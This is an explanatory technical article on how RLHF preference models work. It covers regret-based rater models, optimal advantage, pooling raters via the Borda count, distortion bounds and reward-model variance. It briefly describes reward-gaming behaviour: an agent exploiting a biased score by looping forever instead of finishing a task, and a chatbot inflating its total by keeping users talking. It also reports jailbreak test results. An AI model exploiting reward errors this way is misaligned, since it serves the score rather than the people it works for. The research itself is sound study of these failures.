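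Knox and colleagues prove that, if the estimate is exact, the mistake leaves the best policies unchanged. Take any reward r̃ whose highest value in every state is 0. No action earns more than 0, so no policy can total more than 0. Every state also offers an action that earns exactly 0, so an agent that always takes such actions totals 0. The best achievable total from any state is therefore 0. Write γ for the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The value of taking action a and behaving ideally afterwards is then

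Q̃*(s, a) = r̃(s, a) + γ · 0 = r̃(s, a).

If the optimal advantage, A*, is used as the reward, an agent can maximize its total reward by always taking the action with the highest immediate reward. This works because the best action in each state has an advantage of zero and no action has a positive one. The action with the highest A* also has the highest Q*, so it is the action an ideal agent would take under the true reward.

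The discount factor determines how much reward an agent will give up now for more later, so changing it usually changes which policy is best. With A* as the reward, a developer can set it to any value, including 0, and get the same best policies, because A* already reflects how much the raters think the future matters.

We can turn r into A* by potential shaping, with V* as the number assigned to each state, and by averaging over the possible results of an action. Skalse and Abate proved that both changes are safe, so if the developer uses the same discount factor as the raters, A* ranks every pair of policies as the true reward does. With a different discount factor, only the best policies are sure to keep their rank, and other policies could look better or worse than they should.

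Using an advantage as the reward also speeds up learning, because the agent finds out about a mistake at once instead of many steps later. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, in 100 random gridworlds, and the agents learned faster from an advantage estimated from 100,000 synthetic comparisons than from the true reward. A developer who knew that the scores were an advantage could skip the learning and pick the highest-scoring action in each state.

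### What estimation error does

The proof requires the highest score in every state to be exactly 0. Fitting does not guarantee this, because adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted preference between two segments of equal length, or between two single answers.

In the example with a reward of −1 per step, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Suppose the fitted scores are all 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. An agent that picks the highest score in each state still walks straight to the goal. But an agent that treats the scores as rewards gains 1 each time it steps away and back, so it will repeat this forever and never reach the goal.

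Knox and colleagues generalize this to loops, segments that begin and end in the same state. If some loop has a positive total score, an agent maximizing the sum of the scores will avoid ending the task, because it can repeat the loop indefinitely. If every loop has a negative total score, the agent will try to end the task, even when the best policy under the true reward is to keep going. Whether the bias does damage depends on whether the agent should finish the task.

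They tested this in 90 small gridworlds, none larger than five squares by two. In 60 of them an ideal agent finishes the task, and in the other 30 it goes on forever. Simulated raters chose by regret, with or without noise, and supplied 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons of segments one or two steps long. In each of 1,080 runs, the researchers compared an agent that picked the highest score in each state with one that treated the scores as rewards. The two performed equally well in 1,005 runs. Of the other 75, 73 differed in the direction expected from the loop totals, and in the remaining two both agents were close to optimal.

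The remedy is to include what happens after a task ends. If a route reaches the goal after one step of a three-step segment, the developer fills the remaining two steps with transitions from the finished state to itself, each with a reward of 0. Comparisons between finished and unfinished routes then depend on the constant, so the data can pin it down. Across 30 gridworlds, this moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, although it didn't get all the way there. According to the paper's main text, it made a large difference to agents that treated the scores as rewards and no noticeable difference to those that picked the highest score. (A figure caption has this the other way round, probably by mistake, since a constant can't change which action scores highest.)

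Subtracting the highest score in each state would set the maximum to 0, and in the 90 gridworlds this removed every difference between the two agents. Knox and colleagues still advise against it because it could change which policy is best if raters actually judge by partial return, whereas adding transitions after the end of an episode is compatible with both models.

### Conversations as one-turn problems

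In a conversation, the state is everything written so far and the action is the chatbot's whole reply. RLHF treats each reply as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. This is hard to justify under the partial return model, because reward is supposed to accumulate over the conversation, and a chatbot that ignores later turns should pass up replies whose benefit comes later.

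Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. A direct answer has a 50% chance of matching what the user meant, and a correct answer is worth 1. A clarifying question annoys the user, which subtracts 0.1, but it leads to a correct answer on the next turn. Raters who judge by partial return score the direct answer at 0.5 and the clarifying question at −0.1, so they choose the direct answer 65% of the time. One-turn training on their choices will teach the chatbot to guess. Raters who judge by regret compare each response with the best available total, which is 0.9. The clarifying question loses nothing and the direct answer loses 0.4, so they choose the clarifying question 60% of the time. One-turn training on these choices will teach the chatbot to ask, because the raters have already taken the next turn into account.

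Knox and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbot developers have been learning an optimal advantage without knowing it. If so, developers are right to treat each turn separately, because the correct way to use an optimal advantage is to pick the reply with the highest advantage at each turn. Their code would stay the same, and only the explanation of why it works would change.

This is an attractive account of why RLHF works, but the paper contains no experiment with a language model. All its tests use gridworlds and synthetic raters programmed to judge by regret. Comparisons of single replies can't show whether raters judge by reward or by advantage, because both models of preference predict choices from a difference between two scores and can fit the same data equally well. Deciding between them requires some other knowledge of what the raters were thinking.

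Raters may not look ahead when they judge clarifying questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters who see only the conversation so far prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a question that leaves the task unfinished. So they based their preference labels on a simulation of the next exchange. A trained model simulated users who each had a particular answer in mind, and a clarifying question scored well if the chatbot's next reply gave those users their answers. When a question and a direct answer did equally well, they preferred the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

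They trained three open language models with seven or eight billion parameters on these labels and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. Accuracy was 4% to 5% better than with standard labels, as measured by F1, which combines the share of wanted answers the model gave with the share of its answers that were right. The models also became about 3% better at judging when to ask. If ordinary raters already judged perfectly by regret, simulating the next turn should add little. But no human rater compared questions with answers in this experiment, so it shows that looking ahead helps but doesn't measure how much raters do it.

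Training one turn at a time avoids the problem with loops, because adding a constant to the score of every reply to a prompt has no effect. The problem could return if developers added up the same scores over whole conversations. On InstructGPT's scale, where human-written answers average zero, a chatbot that usually scored above zero could raise its total by keeping the user talking.

### What raters believe about the agent

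Optimal advantage assumes ideal behaviour after the action that the rater is judging. Real policies are not ideal, and the KL penalty limits how far they move toward the highest-scoring replies. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, from negative regret, which earlier work had treated as the same quantity. On the stricter definition, negative regret is Q^π − V*, where Q^π is the total reward that the agent's actual policy π would collect after the action. The two are equal only if π behaves ideally after the action.

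*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the stricter definition to language models, including the intermediate steps of their reasoning, and reports consistent gains on mathematics benchmarks and human preference datasets. This is the closest thing to a test of regret on language data, but it tests a training method, which can improve results without describing how raters choose.

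Raters have to guess how the agent will behave after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ideal agent in the regret model with the agent the rater imagines. In the example of the ambiguous question, suppose the rater thinks the chatbot will use the user's clarification properly only half the time. Asking is then worth 0.4 and answering directly 0.5, so the rater now prefers the direct answer. If training would have made the chatbot good at following up, it has learned not to ask because the rater underestimated it.

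Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward a policy can lose because of a rater's beliefs, assuming that raters compare single actions without noise and the trained policy obeys every preference. They define the ideal belief as the one whose preferences lead to the best policy that training can produce. If a rater's estimate of an action's value differs from that ideal by δ, the policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in total reward, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, the limit is ten times δ.

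The simulations used a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliffs, and varied how often the agent moved at random. An agent that never moved at random earned 7.9 on average when the simulated raters knew this, and 3.5 when they thought it moved at random half the time. An agent that moved at random half the time earned −7.4 when raters knew this, and −8.5 when they thought it never did, because their preferences led it too close to the cliffs. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates of random movement. The exception was 10%, where the agent did better with raters who thought it never moved at random than with raters who knew the true rate.

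The researchers tested whether real people's choices depend on such beliefs by showing participants pairs of simulated driving videos. Both cars drove legally, but one drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

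People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. A crash video might make people more cautious about driving in general, regardless of their opinion of this car. But participants' written comments suggest that the video did lower their opinion of the car's abilities. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour as training proceeds.

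### Teaching raters to fit the model

Developers could also keep the preference model and change how raters choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. When they showed people each route's partial return or regret, people's choices followed that number more closely, even though nobody told them to use it. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because calculating either number requires knowing the true reward.

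Training the raters is more practical. The researchers taught ten people to judge by partial return and ten by regret, and compared each group with ten untrained people. Both kinds of training shifted choices in the intended direction (p < 0.01). Training in regret led to better learned rewards, but training in partial return led to worse ones, even though people's choices fitted the model better. This is because partial return comparisons can leave out information that the agent needs.

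In an example from the 2022 paper, an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a bet with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The bet is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. Raters who judge by partial return and never make mistakes prefer a win to playing safe, and playing safe to a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so their preferences don't reveal whether the bet is worth taking. Raters who judge by regret prefer the bet when the prize is 11, even if they see it lose, and prefer playing safe when it is 9.

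Training didn't always carry over to a new task. After learning a model in the delivery game, people judged routes in a new game about a spaceship. Those trained in partial return still followed it, but the choices of those trained in regret fitted regret no better than untrained people's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the calculations tired them out, and participants' own reports of how well they could concentrate support this. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people's choices in the new game fitted regret better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted partial return.

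Rewording the question is the easiest change. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect on how well choices fitted regret. Each version had only nine participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

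The same researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, which made it possible to tell good decisions from good luck. They meant one question, which asked which path people would "prefer to start with", to make people count lucky and unlucky results, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. This is weak evidence because each question had only ten participants, but it suggests that developers can't predict how instructions will affect raters just by reading them.

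Luck matters less when raters compare single replies, because they don't see how the user responds and can only imagine it. Their instructions may affect whether they try. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for language models that learn from longer interactions, where the choice between partial return and regret would affect the fitted scores as well as their interpretation.

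## Merging many raters into one score

Two raters who understand their task perfectly may still disagree because one likes short answers and the other likes thorough ones. Developers pool the comparisons before fitting the reward model, so it has to give each answer a single score without any information about which rater made which choice. The fitting procedure therefore determines how much each rater's opinion counts, even if the developers never considered the question.

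### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, the day of the week, and random slips of judgement.

They prove that, when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

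BC(a) = the average, over the other answers b, of P(a random rater prefers a to b).

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for each answer. The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's total wins, whether or not raters agree. The same fact protected the ranking from non-logistic noise.

A rater with firm preferences adds to an answer's Borda count the share of other answers they like less. The count therefore reflects where each rater ranks the answer, but not how much they prefer it to the next one. Strong likes and dislikes carry less weight than they would in an average of people's satisfaction. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be good or bad, because a chatbot that maximized average satisfaction might cater to a few people with extreme preferences.

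### When the pooled ranking matches average satisfaction

Their main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction, or utility, by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention it. But four in five comparisons favour the answer that leaves the grant out, so its fitted reward is 1.39 higher.

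Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which this doesn't happen. For each answer, take the difference between its utility to a random rater and its average utility. If these differences are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility (given a mild technical assumption that normal and uniform distributions satisfy). Roughly, raters may disagree, but they must disagree about every answer to the same degree. The answer that mentions the grant breaks this condition because its utility is 2.2 below its average for most users and 8.8 above it for the rest, while the answer that leaves the grant out has the same utility for everyone.

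A better method of fitting the score would not solve the problem. If the low-income students gained 1 instead of 10, users with firm preferences would make the same choices, but the average user would now lose 0.6. The same data can therefore come from two populations for which opposite answers are better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

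Noise in people's choices gives some information about how strongly they feel, but not enough. If every student follows the logistic formula, the grant answer wins 42% of comparisons instead of 20%, because richer students have little at stake and often pick it by chance. If the richer students lost only 0.1, the grant answer would win 58%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the impossibility result to any continuous formula for noisy choice, as long as there are at least two types of rater.

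Pooling does this damage only when the prompt leaves out relevant context. If a student writes that their family can't afford tuition, that information is part of the reward model's input, so the model can score the grant answer highly for that prompt. Pooling does the most harm when users have different needs but ask in the same words.

### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

Hidden context can also come from the developers. In some comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset, raters were choosing the more helpful answer, and in others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both sets does not receive the instruction that applied to each comparison.

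To measure the effect, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set and on the two combined. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful answer, and they counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

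| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, normal curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, fixed values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

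The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone did. A harmful answer that does what the user asked wins easily on helpfulness, which can outweigh its losses on harmlessness.

The distributional models in the table give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version outputs the mean and spread of a normal curve, and the other outputs probabilities for a fixed list of values. Training computes the chance that a score drawn for one answer exceeds a score drawn for the other, and adjusts the model so that this chance matches the raters' choices. An answer that raters disagree about gets a wide range.

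This lets developers detect hidden context without knowing its source. In the normal-curve version, the text of the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the labels were combined. Detecting the conflict did not fix it, since both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard pooled model did when answers were ranked by average score. The improvement came from risk aversion, scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its range so that divisive answers score badly.

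Risk aversion suits this case because the disagreement was about harm. It would not help the low-income students, because the grant answer is also divisive and its worst outcome is a loss of 1. A risk-averse chatbot would therefore leave the grant out too.

### Voting axioms

The connection with voting lets researchers apply two centuries of work on elections. Suppose five raters rank three answers from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. An option that beats every rival by majority is called a Condorcet winner, and many theorists think a good voting rule should always choose it.

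The pooled fit ranks B first. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), and C wins 20%. The best-fitting scores put B 0.31 above A and A 1.24 above C. These scores imply that raters prefer B to A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. B leads because the data include comparisons with C, which all five raters like less than B. If developers had compared only A and B, the reward model would have ranked A first.

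B may be the right choice. No rater puts B last, while two of the five put A last. If the other three barely prefer A to B, then B probably gives more satisfaction on average. But suppose the answers A, B and C are worth 10, 1 and 0 to each of those three, and 0, 2 and 1 to each of the other two. The average utilities are then 6, 1.4 and 0.4. In every pair the majority prefers the answer with the higher average, but the pooled fit still ranks B above A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, so the learned reward can disagree with average utility even when the majority agrees with it.

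The Borda count also gives raters who know how developers will use their choices a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's three supporters pretended to like B least, ranking the answers A, C, B, the pooled fit would put A first.

Sometimes no answer is a majority favourite. If equal numbers of raters rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Every rater is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model gives the three answers equal scores, which is reasonable given the symmetry, but it then predicts an even split in every comparison when the real split is two to one.

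### Does one label per pair explain the success of RLHF?

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF works so well, despite violating nearly all the standard voting axioms, because developers usually have only one rater judge each pair of answers. The paper proves that if every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, Bradley–Terry fitting is Condorcet consistent, meaning that it ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. The fitted ranking also matches the full majority ranking if the majority preferences form one.

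The proof works because each win rate is then either 0% or 100%. An answer that beats all its rivals wins 100% of its comparisons, so no other answer can have a higher Borda count. An answer that loses to it can no longer make up for that loss by beating a weak rival by a wide margin.

However, the "majority" in this theorem is a majority of the labels collected for each pair, and each pair gets only one label. With the five raters above, suppose developers pick a rater at random for each of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and the fit ranks it first. B wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a circle and all three answers tie. B therefore comes first slightly more often than A, even though a majority prefers A to B. If one rater ranks all three answers, as InstructGPT's raters did, A comes first 60% of the time. In both cases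 the fit matches the labels, but the labels are only a small sample of what the raters want.

A neural reward model largely undoes the effect, because it gives similar answers similar scores, even across prompts. If a thousand similar prompts each have one label per pair, A-like answers beat B-like answers in about 60% of the training cases, and B-like answers beat C-like answers in all of them. These are the pooled win rates, which put B first. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that RLHF follows the majority of raters, so it explains little of the method's success. Xiao and colleagues describe the consistency as largely incidental, a by-product of the cost of labels.

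They also propose a version designed to follow the majority. Developers would collect several labels for each pair, keep only the majority's choice, and fit the reward model to those choices. In the five-rater example, A would then beat both rivals and rank first. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat. This version needs many more labels, and it would be worse for the low-income students. In the pooled fit, their 20% of the choices at least narrows the gap between the two answers, whereas a majority vote would record a unanimous preference for leaving the grant out.

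### How much satisfaction pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse off a method can leave people, which we cannot learn from knowing that the method breaks a voting axiom. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. With a distortion of 2, users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

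In their model, each user's utility u for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and the user prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))). The number s says how decisive people are. At s = 1, a user picks the best possible answer over the worst possible one 73% of the time, and at s = 5, 99.3% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, then even with unlimited data no method can guarantee a distortion below

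D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

provided there are many possible answers. D(s) is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5 at s = 10.

In the proof, a small group of users gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and a tiny, equal amount from each of the rest. The sizes of the two groups balance so that every answer wins half of its comparisons. Nobody can then tell from the data which answer is special, although at s = 5 its average utility is 2.5 times that of the others. Someone who cares a hundred times as much as another person can't choose an answer more than 100% of the time, so the comparisons don't record how much more they care.

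RLHF's distortion can exceed this minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, it is at most D(s)², which is 1.17 at s = 1, 6.4 at s = 5 and 25 at s = 10. For very decisive users, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about s, twice the minimum. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis. Nash learning, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy, achieves the minimum.

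With a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with s. In a version of their construction with s = 5, 97% of users value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 3% value only B, at 1. C appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as A or B. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because the 3% strongly prefer it. Since almost every comparison involves C, the fit ranks B above A, although A's average utility is more than six times B's.

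This does no harm if the policy can answer C, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit prevents the policy from writing it often. Its answers will then mostly be A or B, and training favours B.

The example depends on raters mostly comparing answers that the reference model would rarely give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference model itself. InstructGPT was close to that situation, since most of its comparisons used answers from the supervised models. A developer who fits a reward model to a public dataset of other models' answers is further from it and has more reason to worry about distortion. All these bounds describe worst cases that the researchers constructed, so they show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens.

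### Rater types and compromise answers

Using DPO to skip the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO also follows the Borda count. They divide people into types, each with its own reward, and compare what DPO learns with the average reward across types.

The result therefore depends on which answers developers happen to compare. In one example, there are two equally common types of rater. Type 1 values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and type 2 values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward. Even with unlimited data, DPO prefers that answer when the third answer makes up 2% of the sample, but prefers the first answer when that share rises to 4%.

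Pooling can also favour compromises that nobody particularly wants. Suppose a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short ones at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries both have an average reward of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, but the pooled ranking puts medium first. The effect is mild here, because medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons. With a neutral reference model and a KL coefficient of 1, a model trained on the average reward would produce medium summaries 26% of the time, compared with 34% for one trained on the pooled choices.

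Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, explain such compromises differently. If a rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the exponential of the fitted reward is proportional to a probability distribution over answers, which they call the rater's implicit preference distribution. Fitting a reward therefore estimates that distribution. This works for one rater, but a mixture of two raters' choices does not generally correspond to the mixture of their distributions.

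In one illustration, one rater likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. A model that assumes a single rater learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys, because their strong, opposing preferences nearly cancel out in the pooled data. A single rater who liked both iced and hot coffee would make quite different choices, and the model would learn that this rater likes both.

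Dumoulin and colleagues repeated this with text. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then used the two models as simulated raters to choose between the sentences in about 33,000 pairs. A model tuned on the pooled choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either simulated rater would have. When a single simulated rater favored both short and long sentences, the tuned model learned to write both. In the coffee example, the researchers separated the two raters' preferences without knowing who made each choice, but the same technique failed with sentences.

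A policy faithful to all raters might give each group's preferred answers in proportion to the group's size, as Xiao and colleagues propose. For the five raters who ranked A, B and C, that would mean giving A 60% of the time and B 40%. The pooled scores instead correspond to A 38%, B 51% and C 11%, although C is nobody's first choice.

Shirali and colleagues show that even knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person allows an approximate correction. If developers can get a choice from every type of rater on every pair of answers, there is an exact method that uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Under the logistic formula, one rater's odds of choosing an answer are e^Δ, where Δ is the answer's advantage for that rater. Multiplying the raters' odds gives the odds that they all choose the answer rather than all reject it, which depend only on the sum of the advantages.

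Among five students from the grant example, four lose 1 and one gains 10. When all five agree, the odds are e^6, or about 400 to 1, that they favour mentioning the grant. But they would all agree in only about one comparison in 190, so most of the data is wasted. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent method that trains the policy directly has to discard the disagreements. Their method also relies entirely on the logistic formula. If the students had firm preferences, they would never all agree, and the method would have no data to learn from.

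One test of the method used Llama 3 8B and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A standard reward model, trained on choices from a random type each time, agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A reward model trained on unanimous choices agreed on 93.9%. DPO's agreement rose by the same amount, from 67.4% to 71.7%. Pooling three conflicting tastes therefore lowered the reward model's agreement by only about four percentage points. This is one of the more encouraging results about pooling, though real users differ in more ways than the length they prefer.

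### Evidence from real groups

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters excluded from their training data almost as well as those of the raters they were trained on. This suggests that pooling raters' preferences loses little information when a company has selected and instructed the raters in the same way. The result is weaker evidence about people the company would not have selected.

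Shirali and colleagues looked for the problem in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys of public opinion. They estimated how much different groups valued each possible answer and calculated Borda rankings. For 306 questions, or 20%, the ranking could change depending on how often each option appeared in comparisons, and for 136 the top option could change. In half of the 306 cases, shifting 23% of the sample from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

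One survey question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When every pair of answers was compared equally often, the Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people with no party preference. The average reward put "not at all likely" first. The rewards were estimated from survey answers, and the respondents weren't judging a chatbot, but the example shows that the compromise effect can occur without made-up preferences.

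Pooled rankings can look stable while individual judgements differ. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts who judged the same 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. The two groups' majority judgements differed on at least 9.2% of the pairs in the main analysis, which leaves out the harder ones. Other ways of counting give figures from 2.5% to 29.8%. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order. This is reassuring for a developer who only wants to know which model is best, but with ten models the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking 86% of the time. A reward model has to rank far more than ten answers, many of which are close in quality.

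The learned scores also match some groups' opinions better than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) used several reward models to score every possible answer to survey questions, then compared the resulting opinions with those of demographic groups. Some reward models matched people's opinions more closely than others, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was much the same for each model. A developer therefore could not expect to serve a poorly matched group better just by switching to another of these models. Pooling raters may not be the only cause, since the opinions reflected in the scores also come partly from pre-training.

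A majority vote on safety labels can remove the judgments of particular demographic groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers rules that describe how different groups judge whether content is safe. Most demographic groups had rules that flagged content the majority had labelled safe, so a model trained on the majority's labels would not learn that these groups consider it harmful. The rules were worst at capturing the disagreements of groups including women, white people and people with a college degree. These groups were the largest in their categories, so their rules were already close to the majority's.

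*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts in one dataset, and suggests that averaging makes models overconfident in the cases where people's values differ. It presents the extension to RLHF reward models as an untested hypothesis, and acknowledges that when two raters outvote a third, the third may have misread the post.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concludes from such findings that developers should stop pooling raters' preferences. It argues that the harms add up, because someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect. Personal reward models also have drawbacks. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where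 a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

These studies measure disagreement and representation, but none measures how much better a group finds a policy trained on its own choices than one trained on pooled choices. That comparison requires data that identify who made each choice, and *Whose Gold?* notes that preference datasets with separate labels from several raters per item are scarce. HelpSteer2, for example, provides only combined scores, with no record of who gave them.

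## Why an inaccurate reward model can still train a good policy

InstructGPT's reward models worked well for training even though they often mispredicted raters' choices. Two experiments in 2024 suggested that a reward model's accuracy was less closely related to the quality of the resulting policy than developers had assumed.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small question-answering models with PPO, using reward models whose training they had stopped at different points. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for judging factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. However, they scored the policies with other reward models, which were right only 70% to 78% of the time. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*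 (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive relationship between accuracy and policy quality in a synthetic setting, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

### Accuracy and reward variance

A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that it ranks in the right order. Reward variance measures how widely it spreads the answers that the current policy is likely to give:

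reward variance = E[ (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² ],

where y is an answer drawn from the policy and r̄(x) is the policy's average score on the prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy.

Accuracy depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, while variance depends on the distances between its scores and on which answers the policy gives. A reward model can therefore have high accuracy and low variance, or the reverse, as in this invented example with two reward models that both score answers from 0 to 1.

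| Answer | True quality | Share of the policy's answers | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | Almost none | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | One third | 0.98 | 0 |
| B | 9 | One third | 0.99 | 1 |
| C | 10 | One third | 1 | 0.9 |

Model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly, but it uses nearly its whole scale to separate D from the rest. Its variance over the policy's answers is 0.00007. Model 2 gets two of the six pairs wrong, putting D above A and B above C, but its variance is 0.20, about 3,000 times as large.

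### Why small differences slow training down

PPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods, which make answers more likely if they score above the policy's average and less likely if they score below it. In the simplest case, a tabular policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes the answer more likely. Without a KL penalty, training changes that number at the rate

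π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x)).

If all the likely answers score close to the average, each of these rates is close to zero. The average learned reward rises at the rate Σ π(y|x)² · (r(x, y) − r̄(x))², which is at most the reward variance.

In the example, the policy's true average quality starts at 6.7 and at first rises about 60 times as fast with model 2 as with model 1, because model 2 clearly separates the bad answer A from the good answers B and C. But model 2 is wrong about B and C, so training with it eventually settles on B, with a quality of 9, while training with model 1 would eventually reach C. A developer who stops early therefore gets a better policy from model 2, even though it is less accurate.

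Multiplying model 1's scores by 100 would fix the problem in this calculation. Real training, however, estimates the rates from a sample of answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that noise may dominate this estimate when variance is low, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise too. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results they report.

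### Two theorems about training time

Language models are not tabular, since changing one parameter affects many answers. Razin and colleagues prove a limit that covers them. The time that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is measured at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. Its constant depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum length of an answer and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters.

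Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance makes the higher derivatives of the objective small, as well as the gradient. The proof requires both, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly once training began.

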